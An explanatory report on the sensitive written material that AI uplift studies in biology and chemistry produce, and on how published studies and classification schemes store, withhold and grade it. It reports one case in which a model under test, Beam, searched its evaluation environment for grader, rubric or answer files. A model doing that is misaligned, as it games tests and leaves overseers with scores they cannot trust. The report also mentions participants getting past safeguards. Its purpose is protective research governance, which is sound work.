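# Secure handling and retention of expert-written material from AI uplift studies in biology and chemistry

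## What written material does an uplift study produce, and why is it sensitive?

An uplift study measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task, compared with people who lack it. AI companies, governments and research institutes run uplift studies in biology and chemistry to find out whether a chatbot would help someone with little training make a weapon. Most are randomized controlled trials, a design borrowed from medicine. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the model and which have only an ordinary internet connection, so that a difference between the groups' results is due to the model rather than to who was in each group.

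In an uplift study, experts write the tasks and the correct answers, participants write plans, the model generates replies, and graders write comments on the plans. Study material means everything written for or during the study, including the experts' notes. Some of it is harmless, such as consent forms, but some could help the kind of person the researchers are trying to guard against, and that material remains stored after the study ends.

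The field is small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven looked at worst-case misuse by an attacker. All but one were randomized trials. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and studies with more participants produce more written material. The interviewees expected three of the studies to remain unpublished for proprietary or security reasons. The term "human uplift study" is still in common use, but Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because not every such study finds an improvement, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly for the same reason.

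### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts safety evaluations in biology by method. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for the model, usually graded automatically. It needs no human participants, so it mainly produces a question bank, an answer key and the model's answers. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards and draw out harmful information. This produces the experts' notes and transcripts, which are full records of their exchanges with the model. Red-teaming often lacks a control group. Without one, it can show that a model provided dangerous information, but not whether the person could have found the same information with a search engine.

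An uplift study is designed to settle that. It also produces a set of attempts by ordinary people with an expert's verdict on each, which the other two methods normally don't. The methods can overlap. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, for example, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions from existing benchmarks, so their uplift study involved answer keys as well as the novices' own work.

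### One study, step by step

This report uses an invented study, called the "example study" from here on, as an illustration. A US AI company wants to know whether its new model would help novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure. It hires an outside evaluation firm, whose staff include one British and one Indian employee. The firm recruits 20 participants and gives 10 of them access to the model. Two graders mark the results. A government partner advises on the threat and receives the final report.

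An uplift study starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what route, and where along that route an AI model could help. The Frontier Model Forum divides the route into ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. Researchers can rarely test the whole route properly, so they pick a part of it, and to pick well someone has to write down which steps stop amateurs. The resulting memo is sensitive because it ranks the obstacles, even though it may contain no procedures.

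The researchers then write the tasks. For a laboratory trial they usually want a proxy task, a harmless task that needs skills similar to those of a dangerous one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for how AI companies report their safety tests, describes participants working on a benign agent in place of a dangerous one. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot, people with no lab experience attempted a complex procedure that is common in ordinary biological research. The task sheet for such a procedure can be unremarkable. The memo in which an expert argues that the procedure stands in for a particular dangerous one is more sensitive, and it is easy to file the two together. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also recommends pilot runs, an ethics review and an advisory board of experts. These precautions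 are sensible, but each one means that more people read the plans.

Other studies skip the laboratory and have participants write a plan on paper. Many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed were highly doubtful that paper plans are a good proxy for a realistic attack. Because nobody can get hurt writing a plan, researchers have less reason to substitute a harmless subject, so the plans may deal with the actual threat.

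An expert then writes the reference protocol, the correct procedure that graders compare answers against. It is accompanied by a rubric, the list of points graders use to score a submission (the plan, answer or write-up that a participant hands in). In their standard for benchmarks, McCaslin and colleagues want companies to report how they made their grading criteria, how they checked them and how far human graders agreed. A team that can report the same things about an uplift study will have drafts, trial markings and records of disagreements between experts in its files.

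The sessions produce the most written material. Zhang and colleagues gave each participant a new document for notes, a PDF of the question, a submission page and a timer. They collected a "best guess" and a confidence rating at intervals, and their platform logged every call to a model. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Researchers who want to measure the most a model can do may also give participants a version without safeguards, in which case the transcripts contain answers that the public version would refuse to give.

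Grading adds score sheets, comments and sometimes a ruling from a third person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, used independent adjudication and a statistical analysis plan registered before unblinding. The last document is the report, which tends to have a full version for a few readers and a shorter one for the public. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public version and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, which then becomes another holder of the material.

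| Step | Documents | Holders in the example study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Threat memo, notes from expert consultations | Company, firm, government partner |
| Task writing | Task sheet, memo linking the proxy task to the dangerous step, pilot results, ethics application | Firm, company, ethics board |
| Reference protocol | Correct procedure, earlier drafts, the expert's list of sources | Expert author, firm, graders |
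| Rubric | List of scoring points, sample answers, notes on disagreements | Expert author, firm, graders |
| Participant sessions | Background questionnaires, working notes, interim answers, submissions, transcripts | Firm, company, and any participant who keeps notes |
| Grading | Score sheets, comments, rulings on disputed marks | Graders, firm |
| Report | Full report, analysis files, public summary | Company, firm, government partner; the summary is open to all |

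### What the experts add to public facts

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information causes harm or helps someone cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, describes several kinds in *Information Hazards* (2011), and two of them matter here. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as a blueprint. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an especially potent idea or data raises the risk, even if the idea or data are already known. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, most of them poor, so anyone who identifies the few good ones saves an adversary much of the search. He adds that the better defenders get at concentrating on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions, such as those in a threat memo, are to the other side.

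The reference protocol and the rubric are hazardous even if they add no new facts, because an expert has already corrected and organized the public information. Suppose the dangerous subject were sourdough bread, and the public sources were forty cookbooks, blogs and forum threads. They contradict one another on timing, several leave out a step that every baker knows, and one misprints the oven temperature. Together they contain everything a novice needs, but his bread still fails because he can't tell which parts to trust. An experienced baker then writes a two-page reference protocol. She picks one method, corrects the misprint, restores the missing step and puts everything in order. The novice would find her protocol more useful than all forty sources.

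Leaking the rubric is arguably worse. Under it, a plan earns no credit if the starter comes straight from the fridge, but loses no points for the wrong brand of flour. This shows a reader which errors ruin the loaf and which details he can ignore. Cookbooks seldom include that information because they describe bread that worked. Graded submissions reveal even more, because each one pairs a plausible beginner's plan with an expert's diagnosis of where it would fail. A beginner with a similar plan can look up his own mistake.

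A reference protocol for a dangerous procedure is meant to describe it step by step, and some biosecurity experts object to sharing that kind of detail. In *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, one expert complained about colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second paper explaining exactly how to misuse the first. Another favoured talking openly about threats but opposed sharing recipes and step-by-step descriptions.

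The uplift studies themselves offer some indirect evidence for this. The control group has the internet, so its scores show roughly how well a novice can do with public sources in the time allowed, while a full score shows how well he would have done with the expert's answer. Zhang and colleagues' novices did far worse with the internet alone than with models. This suggests that a novice can't necessarily assemble the facts just because they are online. It doesn't prove that a stolen protocol would turn a novice into a competent attacker, since he would also need hands-on skill, equipment and materials.

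### How much of it is public already?

Several experts in the 80,000 Hours interviews thought that worries of this sort go too far. One argued that an adversary capable of exploiting modern biotechnology can probably read the literature too, and that someone without those skills would struggle to use a new idea. Others said that secrecy reduces the number of people working on the problem and keeps outsiders from catching mistakes. One gave the example of the staff who screen orders for synthetic DNA. They have to judge whether an order is dangerous, but the government, worried about information hazards, shares with them only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. Bostrom himself warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the information is worth having.

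The counter-view has some historical support. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes how al-Qaeda's anthrax programme worked from peer-reviewed articles in well-known journals. The group got as far as a rudimentary laboratory without confidential files. The planned large-scale release never happened, however, and Atanda and colleagues present the episode as a warning about open publication, so it can be used to support either view.

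An AI model might supply the skill a novice lacks, which is why uplift studies exist. This weakens the counter-view, which assumes that people without skills can't use what they read. However, if a chatbot will write out a procedure on request, hiding the expert's version protects less than it used to. Almost nine in ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information (information with both peaceful and harmful uses) despite the models' safeguards. The chatbot's version may be wrong, though, and a novice would struggle to tell. Someone with the rubric could check the answer point by point and ask again until it passed. On that reasoning, better models make a stolen reference protocol less valuable and a stolen rubric more valuable.

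The counter-view fits only some of the study material. It fits questions from public benchmarks, blank questionnaires, consent forms, most of the statistical plan, and a textbook procedure used as a proxy task, provided the memo explaining the choice of procedure is kept elsewhere. It probably also fits many ungraded submissions from the internet-only group, which are largely paraphrases of web pages, though a strong one may itself be a decent protocol. It fits badly for the threat memo, the rubric, graded submissions, a corrected reference protocol for a dangerous step, and transcripts from a model without safeguards. The expert's list of sources is a harder case, because every item on it is public but the list is still an attention hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting takes a similar position, and would keep fully specified threat models and the in-depth methods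 of uplift studies private or among trusted parties.

### Counting the copies

All of these documents exist more than once. In the example study, participants in both groups hand in their work through a web page that the company runs, and each of the 20 submissions then sits in five places:

- the evaluation firm's file store
- the backup of that store
- the company's logs
- the first grader's computer
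- the second grader's computer

Twenty submissions stored in five places make 100 copies. This can happen without any carelessness, because the graders need something to read and the firm has good reason to keep a backup. That excludes transcripts, working notes and every draft of the rubric. If the government partner asks for the submissions along with the report, the count rises to 120. If each grader's computer also backs itself up to a cloud account, that adds another 40, which the firm may not know about.

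## What do published studies say about how they handled their material?

Researchers who publish uplift studies explain their statistics at length but mention their file-keeping only in passing. Most of what an outsider can learn about storage and access comes from passages about other things, such as how the team kept graders from knowing who had used a model. A team that says little about storage and access may still have strict rules, and may keep them private because describing where the sensitive files are stored would help anyone who wanted to steal them.

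### What the studies did and found

The early controlled studies had people plan attacks on paper. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) list ten earlier evaluations in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They report that in a study published in 2024, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet and others also had a language model, and RAND found no significant difference in how viable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI's study of the same year tested 50 experts and 50 students. GPT-4 gave them at most a mild benefit, which was no longer significant once OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

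In 2025 Anthropic ran trials with eight to ten people per group and reported them in a system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model. Gupta and colleagues report a 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4, and Zhang and colleagues note that these trials contributed to the model's stricter safety designation. Gupta and colleagues compare all these studies by subject, sample size, design, statistical method and result, but not by how the researchers handled the plans.

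Two later studies had participants do laboratory work, using harmless procedures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin. On the first attempt, one of the five people with only the internet finished, compared with three of the five who also had OpenAI's o1 model. With only ten people, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the published totals after a second attempt contradict each other.

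*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a much larger trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

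The 57 novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did all their work on screen. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and with that access they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, returned to written attack plans with far more participants. They report 527, although the group sizes in their table add up to 531. One group wrote a plan using internet search, then revised it on a second day with a model that its developer had not yet released. Another group had only internet search, and a third had the model from the start. By criteria the researchers set beforehand, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. In chemistry, where 137 people took part, the science in the plans did not improve. But experts judged the model's instruction to be at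 expert level or better in 69% of the chemistry cases, so those transcripts may be more useful to an attacker than the result suggests.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller planning study. Beam is the company's first open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it. The company gave ten people Beam and ten others Kimi K3, a competing open model. They had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical influenza virus that scientists have already reconstructed and described. Everyone had a model, so the trial compares the two models but can't show how much either helps beyond what the internet provides. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but a single Kimi user with 56 points accounts for most of that difference.

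### What the researchers kept out of print

Zhang and colleagues explain their choices most fully. They left out operational and instructional detail and reported aggregated results. They also concede that the finding is an attention hazard, since it shows that a chatbot can make up for some of the missing expertise that used to hold novices back. They published anyway because they argued that withholding the evidence would delay safeguards. Participants had to agree not to share the benchmark questions outside the study. Scale AI, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, states that it maintained participant privacy and benchmark confidentiality throughout, but doesn't describe how.

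Keeping questions secret also protected the measurements, because a leaked question bank can spoil a study even if nobody who would misuse it reads it. A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of the benchmarks.

Reflection AI describes the structure of its rubric but doesn't publish the indicators. There are 14 pass/fail indicators with different weights, which make up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depends on how far a plan gets through the stages in order. The Active Site team released its preregistration appendix, statistical plan and analysis code, but its data-availability statement doesn't list the transcripts or the participants' lab notebooks. The Los Alamos researchers had less reason to withhold details because their task was harmless, and they describe it down to the catalogue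 number of a laboratory kit.

Gupta and colleagues withhold the attack plans but publish excerpts from the grading guidelines and, for each scenario, the agent, the attacker's goal and his budget. A chart shows at which stages of an attack the model's help made a difference. Publishing some of these details arguably goes against the Frontier Model Forum's advice to share fully specified threat models only with trusted parties. However, the developer trained the model against the weaknesses the study had found, updated its content filters and tested it again before wider release. The retested model no longer exceeded the thresholds, so the chart describes a version that the public can't use. The chart could still give some indication of the strengths of other models from the same period.

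### Who reviewed the studies

Los Alamos's own review board for human-subjects research approved the laboratory's pilot. Advarra, a commercial review board, approved the Active Site protocol and every amendment to it. Such boards exist mainly to protect participants, and their approval doesn't mean that anyone considered how a stolen file could be misused. The Los Alamos researchers note that research without federal funding may not need formal review, but they recommend it anyway because they think it helps establish the work's legitimacy.

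Active Site also had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which advised on the study's design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Among the five recent studies, this is the clearest case of a body that could presumably have stopped a paper. The acknowledgements name ten board members, including one representative from each of two funders. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which therefore had a say in whether a study of its members' products was published.

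Outside experts also took part in the two planning studies, but their role was to write rubrics or grade plans, not to review how each team handled its files.

### Where the plans and transcripts went

The Active Site team reports that it kept attendance records, surveys and task results in REDCap, a research database, and lab notebooks and sequencing files in Google Drive. Monitoring programs recorded which applications and websites participants used. An ordinary cloud drive is a defensible choice for harmless tasks. The transcripts are harder to judge, because their content depended on what participants chose to ask. The 77 participants with access to models each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 65,000 prompts in total over the 37 sessions that an average participant attended. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges).

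Several of Active Site's precautions against cheating would also have made leaks harder. Participants worked on laptops and phones that the study supplied, could access their assigned tools only during study hours, and had no email or messaging. Staff knew them by pseudonyms. An independent statistician entered the list of who had which tools into a database that hid it from staff.

Zhang and colleagues separated roles in a similar way. The authors who collected the data couldn't see the answers to the private benchmarks, and they received no results until collection had ended. This resembles need-to-know, the rule that people read only what their assigned work requires. But the separation was meant to prevent bias, so the reason for it ends when the analysis begins, even though the answer key is still sensitive. Participants kept their notes in Google Docs and also uploaded them as PDFs,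 so there were at least two copies of each set. Participants with models also exported and uploaded the long reports that one research tool had generated.

The study by Gupta and colleagues describes the longest sequence of people reading participants' plans. Participants typed their plans into a form in a shared online workspace. Each facilitator supervised roughly 5 to 15 participants, checked their plans for completeness, and removed phrases that revealed the use of a model, such as "the LLM told me". After a second check, the team uploaded each plan to another platform, where it received four to six expert ratings. Based on the published group sizes, participants wrote about 700 plans, so experts did at least 2,800 readings, not counting those by facilitators and checkers. The study also produced 6,829 conversations with the model.

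Before the sessions, participants received a completed sample plan showing how much technical detail the researchers wanted. Gupta and colleagues don't say what the plan was about. A team that borrows their design could choose a harmless topic for the sample plan, since the sample will probably be the most widely copied document in the study.

Both planning studies used an alias to hide the model's name from participants. Both also involved Nemesys Insights, whose staff co-wrote Gupta and colleagues' paper and built the rubric for Reflection AI. The field has few such specialists, so a firm that keeps what it works on may hold sensitive material from several developers at once, and a theft there would do more damage than a theft from any single study.

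The model under test may also look for rubrics, which is a practical reason to store them on systems it can't reach. In a separate automated evaluation, Reflection AI noticed Beam searching its test environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. Beam found nothing useful. If it had found a rubric, it could have written its answers to fit the marking scheme, and the score would have meant little.

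In their accounts of how they ran the studies, none of the five teams gives a date or a method for destroying anything.

### Proxy tasks and abstract rubrics

Researchers can also produce less sensitive material by using a proxy task or an abstract rubric. An abstract rubric keeps the dangerous subject and changes only the scoring list, leaving out the most useful details. A proxy task removes more hazardous text, because the protocols, submissions and grading comments become harmless along with the task.

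The Active Site trial used five proxy tasks, which the researchers made biologically unconnected so that nothing from one could combine with another into something dangerous. They gave participants goals but no protocols. Most results came from instrument measurements, such as the share of a participant's cells that were alive, so graders could use a few numerical thresholds instead of a detailed written answer.

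This approach reduces validity, meaning how well a result reflects the real threat. The Active Site researchers left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they didn't require participants to combine the steps into one project. They acknowledge that their results can't show whether a novice could carry out the whole process alone.

The Los Alamos researchers argue that a good proxy task is safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance. A resolving task is hard enough that almost nobody in the control group can finish it, which leaves room for the model to make a difference. A representative task resembles something the attacker in the threat model would do. A segmented task lets a person who fails one part attempt the next, and an objective task relies on measurements rather than an observer's opinion.

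The researchers' own task was poor at showing how much AI helped. Volunteers without AI mostly managed it, partly because staff helped anyone who was stuck. The researchers suspect that finding a task that is representative and can also show AI's effect would take an immense number of trial runs. They suggest choosing a task that fits the threat model and then making it harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples.

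When planning its trial, Active Site expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even a well-chosen proxy covers only part of a threat. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats the Active Site trial as a test of physical skill and Zhang and colleagues' study as a test of knowledge and reasoning. The commentary also considers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and leaves the execution to trained staff or an automated laboratory. A harmless bench task would measure a barrier that this novice doesn't face.

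In Reflection AI's study, by contrast, two outside specialists and Nemesys Insights' own experts drew up the 14 indicators and deliberately omitted several key ones so that the rubric would not itself be an information hazard. If the sourdough baker likewise deleted the line about using a starter straight from the fridge, a thief would learn less from her rubric. But her scores could then be too high or too low, because a plan that used a cold starter could earn full marks and a plan that warned against it would get no credit for the warning.

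Omitting key steps from a rubric does limited harm when researchers use the same rubric to compare two groups, unless one model is especially good at those steps. The omission matters more for a claim about the absolute level of danger. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift in biology. The 17 zeros are consistent with this, but the support is weak because the rubric lacked some key points and the trial had 20 participants and no group working without a model. The company treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

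Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out a section of their instructions to participants, and three of the ten rubric points depended on it. They scored participants on the other seven and warned that the scores were no longer strictly comparable with those of the models. Two studies that deliberately dropped different points from a rubric would have the same problem.

An abstract rubric doesn't make the submissions any safer, because Reflection AI's participants were still planning the actual task. Most of their plans are probably worthless to an attacker, but the one that scored 56 points may well be more sensitive than the rubric.

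Gupta and colleagues made graded plans less revealing by having experts rate each stage on general qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The guidelines told the experts not to supply missing details or identify the steps that were wrong, so grading added only numbers to a plan.

Using general ratings had two drawbacks. These ratings depend heavily on the rater's judgement, so the researchers needed at least two technical and two operational experts for each plan, plus another when scores differed widely, which meant more people read every plan. The researchers could also tell from the ratings that a model helped, but not why. Gupta and colleagues recommend, as a high priority, investigating why and where the model improved radiological plans, and comments from the graders might have answered part of that. A team could ask a few trusted experts to write such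 comments on a small sample of plans, and guard that sample more closely than the rest.

### What each study discloses

A dash in the table means that the researchers' account of the study doesn't cover the point. They may still have taken the precaution.

| Study | Kept out of print | Review | Storage and access | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | Little need: harmless task, described in detail | Los Alamos human-subjects board | — | — |
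| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | Transcripts and notebooks are not among the listed public files | Advarra; advisory board that authorised publication | REDCap, Google Drive, monitoring software, study-owned devices, blinded staff | — |
| Zhang and colleagues | Operational and instructional detail | — | Google Docs, uploaded PDFs, logged queries; data collectors could not see private answers | — |
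| Gupta and colleagues | Attack plans | — | Online workspace, separate grading platform, facilitator checks, blinded graders, model alias | — |
| Reflection AI | Rubric indicators, some of them omitted even from the rubric | — | Model aliases | — |

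## How is the sensitivity of each item judged?

A team needs to know which of its files are dangerous before it can decide where to keep them and who may read them. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours explained that a US government contractor who discovers a new vulnerability has to grade it with a classification guide, and argued that researchers outside government need their own guidelines. Nobody appears to have published such guidelines for uplift study files.

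Three published schemes address similar judgments but were designed for other purposes. RAND's framework is for deciding whether to carry out and publish biosecurity research. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers are for deciding how widely to share the details of an AI evaluation, and the Biosecurity Data Levels apply to datasets that could train biological AI models.

Screening by funders is less helpful. The first question in *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is whether the proposed research is entirely in silico, meaning that it involves no laboratory work. If it is, funders have to rely on other guidelines, because NTI is still developing its guidance for such research. This would apply to an uplift study in which people only write plans.

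### RAND's risk matrix

Atanda and colleagues wrote their framework for RAND's centre for biological threats, but intend other institutions to adapt it. The lead researcher fills in a two-part form.

The researcher submits Part I with the project proposal, and it typically takes less than half an hour to complete. The researcher first states whether the project is likely to uncover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or make an existing hazard worse. If not, the researcher skips the remaining hazard questions. Otherwise, the researcher describes the information, who could exploit it, how severe the harm might be and how to reduce the risk. The form also covers benefits, including those that would be lost if the information stayed secret. The organisation's leaders then approve the project, reject it or require precautions.

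Part II has 16 questions and takes about an hour. It is due within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint, because researchers often can't tell what hazards a project will create until they are working on it. At the end of the project, before publication, the researcher completes both parts again. The leaders compare the new answers with the old ones and look for unexpected hazards.

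The eight-week limit is too long for an uplift study. An expert writes the reference protocol and the rubric before the first participant arrives, so by week eight the graders may have had both for a month. The evaluation firm in the example study would do better to complete Part II as soon as the rubric is written.

In Part II the researcher scores likelihood from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly") and consequence from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The likelihood scale is adapted from a US intelligence directive with seven probability ranges. According to the research notes *Seven-Point Probability Scale Confirmed* (2026), the directive's lowest ranges are 1–5% and 5–20%, and its highest are 80–95% and 95–99%. Atanda and colleagues merged the bottom two and the top two, so a likelihood score of 1 covers everything up to 20%.

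Scoring then takes five steps:

1. Score four questions on likelihood and four on consequence.
2. Average each set.
3. Convert the two averages into "anchored" scores, using RAND's forms.
4. Find the pair of scores on a five-by-five grid, which gives a risk group.
5. Read off the outcome for that group.

The consequence questions include how well anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to a culprit. Atanda and colleagues concede that a researcher may lack the expertise to answer these. They accept "I don't know" and expect the leaders to look into it, so one of the two scores may depend heavily on guesswork.

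Low-risk research goes ahead without restrictions. Intermediate-risk research also goes ahead, but the researchers leave hazardous information, such as methods or sensitive datasets, out of what they publish. If the risk is high, they can do the work but share the results only with selected people on a need-to-know basis. If the risk is critical, they don't do the work.

Atanda and colleagues give the example of an imaginary study with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, meaning that the chance of misuse is about even and the impact would be the second mildest on the scale. These scores put the study in the intermediate group, so it proceeds and the researchers publish it without the methods or sensitive data. For an uplift study with the same scores, the researchers would publish how well each group did but withhold the reference protocol and rubric.

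The grid does not distinguish well between rare, severe events. Suppose a leak of one document has a 0.01% chance of leading to an attack that harms a million people, and a leak of another has a 1% chance. The expected harm is 100 people for the first and 10,000 for the second, yet both documents score 1 for likelihood and 5 for consequence, which puts them in the intermediate group. Atanda and colleagues warn about this part of the grid and recommend calculating expected harm directly or comparing the event with other unlikely but severe ones.

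Their warning covers much of what an uplift study produces. Most leaked rubrics would probably never reach anyone able to use them, but the harm if one did could be enormous. Calculating the expected harm requires estimating that small probability, and nobody has good data for doing so.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts information by who should see it. The tiers reflect preliminary thinking among the Forum's members, which have an interest in how much they must disclose.

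Tier 1 is for the public and includes the research question, the general field, the study's broad design, the participants' expertise, the models tested, sample tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the limitations. Developers can also publish their methods and results in full when they use a public benchmark.

Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, established researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. It contains fully specified threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques researchers used to get better performance from a model. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted would make those techniques public, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in Tier 1.

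Tier 3 is private. Only people who need the information to make a decision should have it, such as staff of the model's developer, the evaluators or a national security agency. This tier covers specific weaknesses in a model, training data that would make a model better at biology, and private datasets.

Under these tiers, the company in the example study could announce that it ran a controlled trial with 20 novices. It would keep the detailed methods in Tier 2 or share them with nobody. Developers can be more open about public benchmarks because the questions are already available, so explaining how the benchmarks work reveals little. A full account of an uplift study would have to describe the tasks and why the researchers chose them, which would reveal much of the threat model. It might also include datasets containing hazardous knowledge. But outsiders can't repeat the study if the methods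 are withheld.

Eight of the 18 categories can change tier depending on the results. If the model in the example study was useless to novices, the company could name it and publish the finding. But attackers could learn from a public report which model to use and for what if the model was a great help with one step and the company had not yet fixed this. The Frontier Model Forum would keep an exploitable weakness private until the developer has fixed it, or for a set period such as 12 months.

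Some experts want more openness about every category when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim. But if a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Any tier a team assigns before it has results is therefore provisional.

Readers may also draw conclusions from what is missing. If a company that usually publishes four pages on biology publishes only one paragraph, they can guess that the result was bad. Bostrom makes a similar point, that visible secrecy can show an adversary where to look. A company could make the guess harder by reporting the same few facts in the same form whatever the result.

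### Five items, graded both ways

The table applies both schemes to items from the example study. The RAND scores are made up for illustration and list likelihood first, then consequence.

| Item | RAND framework | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Task sheet for a textbook procedure used as a proxy task | 1, 1: low; no restrictions | Tier 1, as a sample task |
| Threat memo | 1, 5: intermediate; omit from publications | Tier 2, or mostly private if the threat is very severe |
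| Rubric for a dangerous step | 1, 5: intermediate; omit from publications | Tier 3, as part of a private dataset |
| Weak, ungraded submission from the internet-only group | 1, 1: low; no restrictions | No exact category; closest to detailed results, Tier 2 |
| Note of a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards but produces only minor help | 3, 2: intermediate; omit from publications | Tier 3 until the company fixes the weakness |

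Both schemes would let the company publish the task sheet. They differ on the other four items.

RAND's grid gives the threat memo and the rubric the same scores, because misuse of either is unlikely but could be catastrophic. The Forum's tiers separate them only if the team treats the rubric as part of a private dataset. Someone else could reasonably call it an in-depth method and put it in Tier 2, where other developers and key vendors could read it. The Forum's list doesn't mention rubrics, so a team that adopts the tiers should decide in advance how to classify them.

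RAND's framework would allow the company to publish the weak submission. The Forum's approach is more cautious, since its members would share something more widely only if they were highly confident that it was safe. For a single plan that paraphrases a few web pages, RAND's approach seems more sensible.

RAND grades the prompt as moderate because the answers it produced in the study did little harm. The Forum grades by the kind of information, and any specific weakness in a model starts in Tier 3. The Forum's grade is safer here because the same prompt may produce more harmful answers to questions no participant asked.

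The schemes also serve different purposes. An intermediate grade from RAND means that the firm should remove the rubric from its paper, but it doesn't determine who may keep the rubric afterwards. The firm could treat whatever it removes as part of the high-risk group, so that only people who need it can read it. A team could also combine the schemes by starting with the Forum's tier and using RAND's scores to move an item up or down.

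### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for new datasets about pathogens. A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn to do if trained on it, and each level adds controls to those of the previous one. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the proposal in *Science*.

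| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Main controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Audit logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, limits on download volume, logs of users' intent |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks, alerts that work across institutions |
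| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use | Trusted research environment, decoy data, checks on how a user types and moves the cursor |
| BDL-4 | How to make viruses with human pandemic potential more dangerous than known natural strains | Pre-screening | Facial recognition, records of where data came from |

In a trusted research environment, approved users run their code where the data is held and can take out only results that someone has checked. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records.

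The levels assume that a model trained without certain data will lack the matching ability. Some evidence supports this. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models make good predictions from genetic sequences alone, without data on what the sequences do. They would have to revise the levels if models could generalise widely from such limited data.

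Grades can also fall. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, raises the question of how the proposal would have worked early in that pandemic.

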